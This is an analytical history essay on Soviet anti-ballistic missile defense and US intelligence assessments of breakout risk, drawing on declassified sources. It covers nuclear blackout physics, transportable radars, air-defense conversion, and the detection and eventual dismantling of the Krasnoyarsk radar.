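The argument about low frequencies concerned blackout, the loss of radio or radar signals in air that a nuclear explosion has ionized. According to *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), a US government handbook, radiation from the explosion knocks electrons loose from atoms and molecules in the air. When a radar wave passes through, its electric field pushes these electrons back and forth, giving them some of the wave's energy.

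In very thin air, the electrons send this energy back out as a wave of the same frequency, and little is lost. Below an altitude of about 40 miles, the air is dense enough that the electrons often collide with atoms and molecules. These collisions turn the energy into heat and weaken the radar wave.

Low frequencies lose more energy because the electric field changes direction less often. It pushes each electron in one direction for longer, so the electron reaches a higher speed and loses more energy when it collides. The standard approximation is:

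**absorption per mile ∝ Nν / [(2πf)² + ν²]**

Here N is the number of free electrons per unit volume of air, ν is the number of collisions each electron has per second, and f is the radar's frequency. Outside the fireball, most of the absorption happens in a layer of air where 2πf is much larger than ν. The absorption in decibels is then roughly proportional to 1/f², so a radar with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the loss.

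Suppose a cloud of ionized air weakens a 150-megahertz signal by 40 decibels, so that only one ten-thousandth of its power gets through. The same cloud weakens a 1,500-megahertz signal by 0.4 decibels, and more than 90 percent of the power gets through. A radar signal crosses the cloud twice, on the way to the warhead and on the way back, so the total losses are 80 decibels at 150 megahertz and 0.8 decibels at 1,500 megahertz.

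Higher frequencies make the radar harder to build. In a phased array, engineers usually place the antenna elements about half a wavelength apart, so at ten times the frequency, a fully filled antenna of the same size needs about a hundred times as many elements.

The handbook's chapter *Radio and Radar Effects* gives some idea of how long the effect lasts. For signals between the ground and a satellite, which cross the same layers of air, interference at 30 to 300 megahertz may last for tens of minutes over areas hundreds of miles in radius. At 300 to 3,000 megahertz, it lasts a few minutes over areas from tens to a few hundred miles across or in radius. Radars that search for distant targets are particularly sensitive because they depend on very faint echoes, so any extra signal loss shortens their range. A tracking radar can tolerate more loss because its target is usually well within range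 when it takes over.

This supports the CIA and State Department's concern about using low-frequency radars to find targets and pass them to interceptor sites. They thought warheads exploding beyond the reach of the defenses could make a peripheral radar useless for minutes to hours.

DIA and Army intelligence replied that every radar is vulnerable to blackout. This argument also has some merit, because the fireball itself blocks signals at frequencies up to 10,000 megahertz for tens of seconds to a few minutes, and even a higher-frequency radar in the interior could not see through it. They also argued that location could help the Soviets, because explosions over the interior would not affect outward-looking radars on the border, and explosions near the border would not blind the engagement radars inside the country.

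They also argued that causing a blackout on purpose would be a major operation. The attacker would have to explode warheads in the right places and then get the main attack through before the air recovered. Pentagon analysts had reached a similar conclusion in a working paper from about 1969, which is in the same file as the National Intelligence Council memorandum. Because blackout was complicated, they considered it a high-risk tactic even with good intelligence, and they thought the United States was unlikely to rely on it. American forces had changed a great deal by 1982, but the timing was still difficult. The physics supported the CIA and State Department's position, but it was much less certain that American commanders could use blackout after a Soviet attack.

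### What the completion dates leave out

The agencies had compared individual Soviet systems with individual American warheads that had no decoys or chaff. They had not analyzed a battle with many warheads and many interceptors, so they could not say how much protection any of the four defenses would provide. The Pentagon paper from about 1969 had already noted that national intelligence estimates did not cover how well Soviet missile defenses would perform, so American planners generally assumed that the defenses would work.

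The 1982 estimate describes the defense's performance only in qualitative terms. With 500 launchers, the Soviets could make command bunkers around Moscow less vulnerable to a substantial American attack, but enough warheads would get through to severely damage most unprotected buildings. With 1,400 to 3,500 launchers that worked reasonably well, they could weaken an American first strike, "perhaps to a significant degree," and weaken a retaliatory one even more.

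The Pentagon paper estimated that almost 2,900 reliable American missile warheads would reach Soviet defenses in 1976, even after a full Soviet attack on US forces. If each of the 2,000 launchers in Option 2 stopped one warhead, about 900 would still get through. That assumes every interceptor works and is close enough to a target, and that none is wasted on chaff. With chaff included, the defense would face about 6,400 objects. The American arsenal of the late 1980s was different, so these figures give a rough sense of scale rather than a prediction for Option 2, but they show why a completed defense would not necessarily have been effective.

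The agencies drew different conclusions from this uncertainty. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that a Soviet defense could change the strategic balance in the 1980s, but DIA thought the Soviets would deploy enough interceptors to be more confident that their most valuable targets would survive even a full-scale American attack. The main text concluded that a defense would complicate American planning even if the United States expected to overcome it.

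### How likely was a breakout?

The agencies estimated the chance of a breakout separately from how quickly the Soviets could complete a nationwide defense. The main text gave a 10 to 30 percent chance that during the 1980s the Soviets would abandon the treaty and deploy more launchers than it allowed. Leaving the treaty and deploying a few extra launchers in 1989 would have counted, even if the rest of the defense took until the late 1990s.

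No agency thought the Soviets were likely to leave the treaty within the next two years or so. According to the main text, the treaty had served them well. It had restricted American defenses and slowed American research while they built up their offensive forces, and they had a working defense around Moscow when the United States had none. Leaving might also provoke a large American military buildup. The analysts thought the approaching end of Leonid Brezhnev's rule would make such a difficult decision even less likely for several years. Brezhnev died in November 1982, four weeks after the date of the estimate.

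Army intelligence put the chance of a breakout at 10 percent or less. It stressed how much of the Soviet leadership, government and military industry was concentrated within the area that the Moscow system could protect. No single site in the United States was worth as much. Army intelligence also noted that limits on offensive missiles let Soviet planners predict the size of an attack, and they would not want to lose that certainty. Yet the Army's intelligence chief also believed that the Soviets could complete a widespread defense in only a few years, at first faster than the United States could respond.

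The State Department's intelligence bureau also considered a breakout unlikely. It believed that the Soviets still feared American technology and manufacturing, as they had in 1972, and that leaving the treaty would hurt them politically in Western Europe.

DIA was more worried. Its director argued that Soviet military doctrine had always called for limiting the damage from a nuclear war, and that Moscow had accepted the treaty when its technology was not good enough. By 1982 the technology had improved. In his view the Soviets had made nearly all the preparations for deployment and could decide to go ahead at any time.

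Agencies that agreed about the radars did not always agree about the likelihood of a breakout. Army intelligence sided with DIA on whether the existing radars were good enough, which affected how fast the Soviets could build a defense, but with the State Department on whether a breakout was likely.

Four months later the agencies repeated the figure of 10 to 30 percent, with the same dissents, in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* (1983), their regular survey of Soviet nuclear forces. Its section on missile defense drew on the 1982 study, so the repetition is not independent confirmation.

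### From lead time to warning time

The dates in the 1982 estimate give lead times. If American analysts noticed nothing until the first extra launchers appeared in 1985, three years after the decision, the warning time for Option 2 would be:

- Force A: 11 − 3 = 8 years
- Force B: 8 to 10 − 3 = 5 to 7 years
- Force C: 6 − 3 = 3 years

The US response in the earlier illustration took four and a half years, which would have been fast enough for Force A and Force B but not for Force C. Earlier detection would help in every case. Construction of new large radars in the interior might reveal a Force A program before 1985. Force B and Force C do not need those radars, so analysts would have to notice other signs, such as new launch sites or increased production.

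The agencies discussed what signs they expected to see in a passage headed "Indications of Postulated ABM Deployments." When the CIA released its volume, it withheld the final section on key uncertainties and nearly all of this passage. The released text gives detailed dates for completing a defense, but no estimate of how soon the agencies expected to detect one.

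## Could transportable radars and air-defense missiles have shortened the wait?

Transportable radars probably could not have shortened the wait by much unless the Soviets had secretly stockpiled them. Soviet crews could set up one interceptor site in about half a year, but a nationwide defense needed many sites, and factories had to make at least one radar for each. Converting existing air-defense missiles would have avoided much of this work, but in 1982 the US agencies thought a useful conversion would require open testing. DIA dissented from that judgment.

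### Flat Twin and Pawn Shop

The fear centered on two radars that the Soviets developed for their rapidly deployable system. Flat Twin, as Western analysts called it, was the engagement radar, and Pawn Shop guided the interceptor toward the warhead. A Flat Twin came in sections that workers could take apart and reassemble, and a Pawn Shop fitted into a van-sized container. American intelligence first saw a Flat Twin in 1971.

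In 1975 the Soviets took apart a transportable ABM radar at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan and moved it to the Kamchatka Peninsula, on the Pacific coast, where their test missiles came down. The move took months, and they had installed the radar by October. Most earlier ABM radars had taken years to build.

The move also raised a legal question. Outside a permitted defense area, the treaty allowed ABM radars only at test ranges, and the list of those ranges that American negotiators handed over in 1972 did not include Kamchatka. The Soviets replied that they already had a range with instrumentation radars there when the treaty was signed. The two governments settled the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, their joint body for questions about the treaty, by agreeing on a text that names Sary Shagan and Kamchatka as the Soviet ABM test ranges.

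The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* treats the Kamchatka radar as practice with battle-management radars. But that radar was a Flat Twin, which was quick to install, so moving it gave Soviet crews little or no practice with the huge radars that took nine or ten years to build. The Flat Twin also already existed, so the few months the move took did not include the time needed to make it.

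### One site and a hundred sites

State Department officials addressed the fear of a fast deployment in a public report on Soviet compliance. The U.S. Senate printed the July 1979 version in a hearing record. The officials wrote that crews could erect one new type of radar in months and place another on prepared concrete foundations. They estimated that a complete site would take about half a year, but a nationwide system would take "a matter of years." They did not consider the equipment mobile, because the Soviets could not readily move or hide it.

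The department issued the original report on February 28, 1978, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). It was meant to reassure critics who feared that President Jimmy Carter was accepting too much risk because he was committed to a new arms treaty. Officials therefore had a reason to play down the danger, but the agencies drew the same distinction between months and years in 1982, under a president who was much more suspicious of the Soviets.

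Crews can work on many sites at once, so the time for a network depends on how many crews there are and how quickly factories deliver radars:

**building time = (sites ÷ crews) × time per site**

**radar time = (sites × radars per site − radars in storage) ÷ radars made per year**

The network is complete when the sites are built and the radars are finished, so whichever takes longer sets the date. The illustrative values below assume 100 sites, each of which takes a crew half a year to build. If the Soviets built the 1,500 aboveground launchers in the agencies' Option 2, each site would have 15.

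| Case | Building time (years) | Radar time (years) | Network complete (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 10 crews, 1 radar per site, 12 radars made per year, none in storage | 5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 20 crews | 2.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 24 radars made per year | 5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 20 crews and 24 radars made per year | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 60 radars in storage | 5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 3 radars per site | 5 | 25 | 25 |

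These times leave out the preparation of factories. In the 1982 estimate, about three years passed between the decision and the first extra launchers.

In every case, a crew with a radar at hand could finish its first site in six months. But quicker assembly would not shorten the wait in the starting case. If each site took three months instead of six, the crews would finish building in two and a half years, but the last sites would lack radars for almost six more years.

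But the defense could be useful before it was complete. At 12 radars a year, 48 sites would have one after four years, and the Soviets would presumably have protected their most valuable targets first.

Stored radars would be the biggest problem for anyone relying on warning, because the treaty did not limit production. In the table, a stock of 60 radars shortens the schedule by more than three years. DIA believed the Moscow production lines could already supply some of the parts, which made such a stock more plausible.

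There was little sign of a hidden stock. American intelligence saw only three Flat Twins and three Pawn Shops, and until 1987 all of them were at test ranges. The Soviets did not use either radar in the rebuilt Moscow system, where the treaty would have allowed them. William Staples, executive secretary of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, circulated draft answers to questions from Senator Jesse Helms, who suspected that a nationwide defense was already emerging (Staples 1987, *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions*). According to the draft, the US government had no evidence that the Soviets were mass-producing the two radars or deploying them secretly. That does not rule out a hidden stock, but the Soviets would still have had to build the sites in the open.

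The 1987 draft gives two to five years to build an ABM launch complex, much longer than the half year in the compliance report. The draft does not specify the kind of complex, so the difference may come from silo construction. If every site took two years, the ten crews in the table would need 20 years to build the network, and finishing in five years would take 40 crews.

### Could a site work on its own?

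The number of radars at each site depended on whether a Flat Twin could work without handover data from a large radar. The agencies largely agreed that, with handover data, the rapidly deployable system could intercept the types of American warhead then in service, at least if they arrived one at a time and without penetration aids.

They disagreed about what a site could do without that help. CIA analysts thought a single Flat Twin working alone would have virtually no practical ability to stop long-range missiles. Each site or defended region would need many of them, because warheads could arrive at the same time from different directions.

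DIA and Army intelligence thought that one Flat Twin could search a useful sector by itself. Missiles from American silos would approach a Soviet target through a fairly narrow corridor, and the two agencies judged that one radar could watch more than that corridor. Submarine-launched missiles could come from other directions, but several radars with adjoining sectors could cover every direction. The agencies added that many regions would not need all-round coverage.

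Both sides therefore expected a site to need several radars if it had to look in every direction. They disagreed about sites facing mainly land-based missiles, for which DIA and the Army thought one radar might be enough. In the table, using three radars per site instead of one lengthens the wait for the network from about eight years to 25.

If the CIA analysts were right, the Soviets could not have saved time by leaving out the large radars. Instead of building the four or five new ones that the CIA considered necessary, they would have had to wait for factories to produce perhaps hundreds of small ones. If DIA and the Army were right, interceptor sites could have kept working after an attack destroyed the large radars on the border, so the Soviets would have had much less reason to build new ones in the interior. The CIA removed some of the technical reasoning before releasing the estimate,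 so outsiders cannot tell which side had the better case.

The United States could also have lengthened the Soviets' task by deploying maneuvering warheads, which would have increased the number of radars Soviet factories had to make. According to the CIA volume, a single Flat Twin radar might be unable to follow more than one such warhead, so a site would need several of these radars against two or more warheads arriving together, even with handover data.

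### The radars at Gomel

In early 1987 the Soviets dismantled radars at Sary Shagan, and some of the equipment disappeared from the range. Helms asked whether the Soviets had secretly deployed it, along with much more like it. By August, American intelligence had traced one Flat Twin and one Pawn Shop to an electronics plant near Gomel, in Soviet Belarus, but did not know what the Soviets would do with them. Staples's draft describes the legal question as still under study.

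The Soviet government said the parts were for civilian use and invited American officials to examine them. President Reagan accused the Soviets of a violation before any of them had done so. Paul Warnke, who had negotiated arms treaties for Carter, told reporters that the charge had no basis and that inspectors should have visited first, according to the Associated Press' *Warnke* (1987).

American officials visited later that December and found the Flat Twin in pieces, as the Soviets had reported, but the US government did not withdraw the charge. In its 1988 instructions, the State Department argued that the Soviets had built a pedestal base for the Flat Twin at Gomel and had therefore begun to deploy it, even though the equipment was not operational. The department wanted the Soviets to cut up or crush every part, including the pedestal. In October 1988, the Soviets offered to destroy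 the parts, and they did so that winter.

The pedestal is reasonable evidence that somebody planned to set up the radar rather than just use it for parts. But a disassembled radar at an electronics plant could not defend anything, and the Reagan administration thought it unlikely that the Soviets were preparing an ABM defense there. Whatever its legal status, the equipment at Gomel did not bring a nationwide defense noticeably closer.

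The episode did show how hard it was to keep count of small radars. The Soviets could hide a Pawn Shop in any large shed, and in 1988 the State Department still could not account for the third one. A single missing radar made no military difference, but a treaty limiting the number of such radars would have been very hard to verify by satellite alone. Even after the parts at Gomel were destroyed, the Soviets still had the designs and any factory equipment they needed to make more.

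### Air-defense missiles as a shortcut

An air-defense site already has launchers, radars and a crew, so converting it would avoid most of the construction in the table. By August 1987 the Soviets had about 1,100 launchers for the SA-10, a modern air-defense system, according to Staples. That was about eleven times the number of ABM launchers the treaty allowed.

Transportable air-defense systems would have had difficulty intercepting long-range missile warheads. If a radar first detects its target 70 kilometers away, an aircraft flying toward it at 300 meters per second takes almost four minutes to arrive, but a warhead moving at 7 kilometers per second takes ten seconds. The warhead is also likely to be a much smaller radar target. Tracking data from a large radar would give the crew more time, but then the defense would again depend on large radars.

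The SA-5 system, which the Soviets had introduced in the mid-1960s, gave American analysts some idea of what an upgrade would look like. During 1973 and 1974, the analysts saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking long-range missiles as they fell toward an ABM test range. The Soviets might have been upgrading the SA-5, or they might have been using its radar to measure the missiles' flight, a use they considered legal. The United States raised the matter, the Soviets denied testing any air-defense radar for ABM use, and the activity soon stopped.

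State Department officials wrote in the compliance report printed by the U.S. Senate that such tracking would have been only a first step. The Soviets would also have needed much more testing, of a significantly different kind, and extensive changes to other parts of the SA-5. American intelligence could observe such changes but had seen none, and it had seen no tests of the SA-5 missile against long-range ballistic missiles.

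Most of the agencies still held this view in 1982. They considered the SA-5 and the SA-10 unsuitable for missile defense as they stood, and thought a secret upgrade would give them at most a marginal capability. Without the treaty or limits on testing, the Soviets could have turned them into an important supplement to a real ABM system, for example to protect small areas or stop missiles launched from China or Europe.

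DIA's director disagreed, and thought both systems might already have a limited ABM role and that the Soviets could improve them further. The CIA deleted words around this judgment, so it is unclear whether the director meant that the Soviets could make these improvements secretly. Even in DIA's view, the SA-5 would have needed handover data, and it could have defended a region only against warheads without penetration aids. It might still have saved some time by intercepting the easier targets and leaving the harder ones to dedicated ABM interceptors.

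Testing gave useful warning only if analysts could tell an ABM test from ordinary work at a test range. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules about operating air-defense equipment while long-range missiles or ABM interceptors were in flight. Three years later, the State Department was still complaining that the Soviets ran ABM radars during launches of air-defense missiles, a practice the rules did not cover.

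The SA-12 was harder to judge because the Soviets had designed it to stop shorter-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. It could have many features of an ABM system for a legitimate reason, and fewer of its tests would look suspicious. In 1982, when it was still under development, the agencies wrote that its faster interceptor might stop most types of American long-range warheads. An SA-12 unit might defend a small area without handover data. This estimate depended on assumptions about the design, and Air Force and Navy intelligence thought more cautious assumptions would make the capability marginal.

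The agencies expected the Soviets to deploy the SA-12 widely in the mid-to-late 1980s. Staples's draft lists one brigade in August 1987, at Stryy in western Ukraine, with the smaller of the system's two versions. American analysts still disagreed about what the SA-12 could do against long-range missiles, but one brigade could protect only a small part of the Soviet Union.

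## What did the Krasnoyarsk radar show about detection and response?

American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar nearly four years after the Soviet government approved it and about four to six years before it was likely to be working. The Soviet government did not agree to tear it down until September 1989, more than six years after the discovery. The radar is the only ABM Treaty violation that Soviet leaders admitted, so its history is the best test of whether radar construction gave useful warning.

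### How late was the discovery?

Soviet leaders approved the radar in September 1979, and American intelligence identified it three years and ten months later, in July 1983. The detection delay may have been longer, because some planning must have come before the approval. In early 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that American analysts thought planning had begun at least five years before the discovery.

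Some of this delay was unavoidable, because satellites could not detect the decision to build the radar. The avoidable part began when workers broke ground. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), which uses the name of a nearby village, estimated that construction had been going on for two to two and a half years. Interpreters had no pictures of the beginning, so they compared the transmitter building with those at Pechora and Sary Shagan. Depending on whether they counted back from the discovery or from their report six months later, work began between early 1981 and early 1982, which was 18 to 30 months before satellites detected it.

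Even that range may be too narrow. The receiver building was 6 to 12 months behind the pace of the earlier radars, which could mean slow construction or a later start.

By July 1983 the radar was hard to overlook, because the frame of the transmitter building was complete and workers had stacked antenna modules up three-quarters of its face. The Los Angeles Times blamed the late discovery on cloudy weather and the long Arctic night. Clouds did interfere, hiding the receiver building in the first picture of the transmitter. Darkness is a weaker explanation, because the site is well south of the Arctic Circle and at least one summer had passed since work began.

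A likelier reason is that nobody was watching the site. According to the Heritage Foundation, the satellite that found the radar was on a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union. The treaty prohibited early-warning radars so far inland, so analysts had little reason to look for one there. They had noticed construction at Pechora, a permitted site, within about 15 months.

### How much warning was left?

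The Soviets stopped building the radar, so nobody knows when it would have started operating. The table instead uses three predictions made at the time. Where a source gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year.

| Source of the prediction | Expected completion | Lead time from September 1979 | Warning time from July 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, early 1985 | 1987 | About 8 years | About 4 years |
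| Time magazine | 1988 or 1989 | About 9 or 10 years | About 5 or 6 years |
| American visitors, September 1987 | September 1989 or later | At least 10 years | At least 6 years |

The middle row comes from Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*. The last row is the most reliable because the visitors had been inside the buildings. It also fits the record of the Pechora and Gabala radars, but it is only a minimum because the Soviets never finished two sister radars.

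The photo interpreters had expected the exterior to be complete by 1986, but as at Pechora, that was a poor guide to when the radar would work.

Nearly half the lead time had passed before the United States discovered the radar, according to the 1987 prediction, or less than 40 percent, according to the visitors' estimate. Either way, the United States had years of notice, though only of one radar and not of a nationwide defense.

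### What was the radar for?

The two governments agreed on the radar's location. It was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across some 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which would have made its location legal.

The angle of the antennas was evidence against this explanation. A phased array can steer its beam well away from the direction its face points, but it works best close to that direction. The faces at Krasnoyarsk leaned back 20 degrees, as they did at Pechora and on the older Hen House radars used for early warning. That angle suits a radar watching for warheads as they come over the horizon. The Hen Houses that mainly tracked satellites had faces at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, so together they covered the whole sky.

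In 1988 the State Department told its diplomats that the Krasnoyarsk radar could not follow spacecraft from the existing Soviet ranges as they entered orbit or landed, and that it would miss the first orbit of any satellite launched from Vandenberg, the US Air Force base in California. The department added that the radar might sometimes track satellites in medium or high orbits, but that the Soviets had better radars for this. Soviet diplomats had suggested that the beam's electrical axis would point at a different angle from the radar's face. The Americans replied that the radar was still best suited to watching the horizon.

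The space-tracking claim was partly true. Podvig is certain that the Soviets would also have used the radar to track satellites, but he thinks it should have counted as an early-warning radar because it was the same type as those at Pechora and Gabala. Soviet officials knew this, and in December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in a note later published by the National Security Archive that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI.

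Critics in the United States made a more serious charge, that the radar was for battle management. The Heritage Foundation made it within weeks of the discovery, arguing that the radar would help predict where warheads would land and closed a gap in Soviet coverage. In 1988 twenty senators argued in a letter to Reagan that the radar's high power and its position near Soviet missile fields also suggested battle management. They also noted that building it inland gave up at least six minutes of warning, which seemed odd for an early-warning radar.

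In The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*, physicist Michael Lewis suggested that the Soviets might have built the radar in Siberia to help defend some of their land-based missiles. Those missiles carried about three-quarters of Soviet strategic warheads, and the United States was about to deploy a submarine missile, the Trident D-5, accurate enough to threaten most of them.

The evidence that the radar was meant for early warning was stronger, and the photo interpreters had reached that conclusion by January 1984. According to The New York Times, Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, told Congress in 1986 that the radar was potentially quite vulnerable and that some analysts therefore doubted its value for missile defense. Its low frequency also made it susceptible to blackout. High power is useful for early warning too, and the lost minutes have a simpler explanation.

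### Why the Soviets built it inland

The inland site was cheaper than a legal one. To cover the same approach legally, the Soviets would have had to build near a remote northern town such as Norilsk, which had brutal weather and lacked the infrastructure for construction. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by Stimson Center cofounder Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. They wrote that Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff swayed the decision, mainly for economic reasons, and that nobody imagined how much political trouble would follow.

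Former officials have some interest in attributing a violation to cost-cutting. But CIA analysts had given the same explanation in an internal report in June 1986, which stayed secret until 2000. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), they concluded that the radar closed a gap in early warning and that the Soviets had put it near existing transportation to save money.

If this is right, the radar was not the start of a breakout, and Soviet leaders went ahead with it knowing they would need a cover story. Whatever the reason for its location, the radar could still have tracked warheads for an ABM system, which is why the dispute over its purpose never quite ended.

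The Soviet Union may not have needed the radar very much. According to Podvig, the only American missiles that could exploit the gap in Soviet radar coverage were Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific. These were not suitable for destroying Soviet missiles in a first strike, so he does not consider the gap a serious problem.

### What could visitors prove?

Three members of Congress, four congressional staff members, two American scientists and some journalists visited the radar in early September 1987. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who favored openness, had obtained permission for the visit. The group spent four hours at the site and took about 1,000 photographs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building.

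The interiors were empty, and the visitors thought the radar was at least two years from completion. They found cheap materials, poor workmanship, and no reinforced concrete to protect the buildings against a nuclear blast. Most floors had fragile windows, and the radar would have relied on outside power.

The visit gave good evidence of the radar's progress, which American officials had until then judged mostly from the exterior. The building was empty, so the radar could not track anything. The visit was much less informative about the radar's purpose, because the Soviets had not installed the electronics that might have revealed it.

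The lack of protection made the radar poorly suited to directing a defense during a large attack. Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the House Armed Services Committee staff, thought it was most likely meant for early warning and was not very good even at that. The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma*, an opinion article from later that month, objected that Soviet military equipment was often crude and that any radar has to be above ground. A mediocre radar might be good enough against the few US missiles that survived a Soviet first strike. The visit could not disprove this argument, which depends on what kind of war Soviet planners had in mind.

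The delegation also announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", which was its weakest finding. The treaty prohibited an early-warning radar in that location even if it was unfinished, and Katayev had conceded this to his superiors nine months earlier. The State Department replied that the visit had not changed its view and that only dismantling the radar would settle the matter.

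Outsiders could also check the site without visiting, by using commercial satellite photographs. In April 1987, Jane's Defence Weekly published a picture of it from the Swedish company Space Media Network. The picture appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

### From discovery to demolition

The discovery quickly became public. Two newspaper columnists wrote about it on July 27, 1983, and nine days later the Heritage Foundation urged the administration to leave the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence. American diplomats raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that fall. In January 1984 the White House issued a report accusing the Soviets of several arms control violations. The newspaper article *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* describes the radar as the most important of these.

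Little happened after that. In early 1985, some Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations", while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the Soviets to resolve earlier charges of violations before any new agreement. The State Department preferred to raise the matter in negotiations and write clearer treaties. Kenneth Adelman, the agency's director, told the Los Angeles Times that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. The Pentagon had not decided to request money for decoys or maneuvering warheads in response.

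The Soviets offered to mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its radars at Thule and Fylingdales. On October 23, 1987, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz said only dismantling it would be enough. A month later, in a paper held by the National Security Archive, senior Soviet officials proposed a fallback: the Soviet Union would remove the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

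By the summer of 1988 Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which under international law would have let the United States suspend some or all of the treaty. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, sent Reagan a staff paper with the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. According to the paper, most of the agencies' experts thought the radar qualified because the work already done had used up part of the warning time. Yet no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and the administration had no military response it wanted to make.

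The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed a declaration. According to the Los Angeles Times, they pointed out that the United States had no prohibited project ready to start, while the Soviets could build a nationwide defense relatively quickly if the treaty ended. A declaration, the strongest legal response, might therefore have helped the Soviets, who had broken the rules. The Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency favored a declaration because they feared that the Soviets could rapidly fit out the standing buildings with radar equipment.

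That fear was hard to reconcile with the visitors' estimate and the delays at Pechora, but it could not be dismissed if the equipment was already in storage. Reagan settled on a compromise in which his diplomats would press for demolition at that summer's review of the treaty and the Pentagon would begin to study possible responses.

At the review in August, Viktor Karpov of the Soviet Foreign Ministry privately conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. According to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, he first suggested baffles that would restrict the beam to space tracking, with American inspections to confirm it. When that failed, he suggested that both countries could run the radar together to track objects in deep space. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it.

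The Americans refused because a working radar would not restore the lead time, whoever operated it. The review ended without agreement, and the United States announced that it would sign no new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In October the Soviets transferred the site to their Academy of Sciences, but Washington called the move unsatisfactory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*. Reagan never declared a material breach, and two days before leaving office he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to do so, according to a later *Editorial Note* in the same series.

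In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar, and this time he asked for nothing in return. The next month he admitted the violation to the Soviet legislature and said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this explanation because Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining paper of November 1987. Demolition began in 1990.

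### Was the warning useful?

Lewis wrote in 1985 that the treaty was designed so that cheating would become apparent long before it mattered militarily, and that it had succeeded in this. He added that detecting a violation was not enough, because someone also had to correct it.

The rest of the story supports the first part of his argument well. The radar never worked, and the Soviets gave it up without the concessions they had sought. The American refusal to sign new treaties seems to have been effective pressure, because Gorbachev wanted an agreement to reduce strategic weapons. American leaders could safely wait because they had found the radar years before it could harm them.

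The treaty did not deter the Soviets from building the radar, even though the main benefit was cheaper construction. They were also slow to correct the violation. If the radar had been ready in 1987, as some Americans expected, the Soviet promise to dismantle it would have come two years after it was finished. By the visitors' earliest estimate, the radar could have been completed in the same month as the promise.

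The halt in construction is arguably a fairer measure than the promise, because it kept the radar from getting closer to completion. It came four years and three months after the discovery, soon enough on all but the most pessimistic prediction. But the halt was easy to reverse, and it depended on Gorbachev, who was not yet in power when the radar was found. American pressure had been much less effective before he took office.

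The six years are probably a poor guide to how quickly the United States would have responded to a real breakout. Officials saw no wider deployment of interceptors, so they had little reason to hurry or to pay for countermeasures. They might have acted much faster if new launch sites had been appearing across the Soviet Union. But they would still have started without a plan, because the Pentagon didn't begin studying possible responses until the summer of 1988, five years after satellites found the radar.

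## How did later estimates and public statements describe the danger?

US intelligence agencies grew less worried about a Soviet breakout as the 1980s went on, but American officials kept warning the public about it. In April 1986 the agencies lowered their secret estimate of the chance of a breakout from 10–30 percent to roughly 10 percent. In December 1988 they judged that the Soviets were unlikely to deploy a widespread defense through at least the mid-1990s. Yet the US government warned in publications from 1985 onward that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" to defend its whole territory, and the George H. W. Bush administration repeated the warning in February 1990.

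The officials who gave these warnings took most of their facts from the same intelligence as the secret estimates, and they usually reported those facts accurately. But they tended to leave out the odds, the disagreements among agencies, and an important assumption behind the completion dates.

| Date | Audience | Document | Description of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1983 | Secret | Survey of Soviet nuclear forces | 10 to 30 percent chance of a breakout in the 1980s |
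| April 1985 | Secret | Next survey in the series | Defense possible by the late 1980s or early 1990s, if preparations had begun |
| June 1985 | Public | Senate testimony | Defense possible by the early 1990s, but this was no prediction |
| October 1985 | Public | State and Defense Department pamphlet | Defense possible by the early 1990s; Soviets "may be preparing" one |
| April 1986 | Secret | Survey of Soviet nuclear forces | Same dates and condition as in 1985; roughly a 10 percent chance |
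| November 1986 | Public | Speech by Robert Gates | Same date and warning as in the pamphlet |
| December 1988 | Secret | Survey of Soviet nuclear forces | Widespread defense unlikely through at least the mid-1990s |
| February 1990 | Public | Report on Soviet treaty compliance | Soviets "may be preparing" a defense, though recent concessions could change this judgment |

### Completion dates that did not move

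CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985) estimated that the Soviets could quickly strengthen the Moscow defenses, cover key targets in the western USSR, and extend protection east of the Urals. It estimated that significant defenses could be in place by the late 1980s or early 1990s. CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) gave the same dates.

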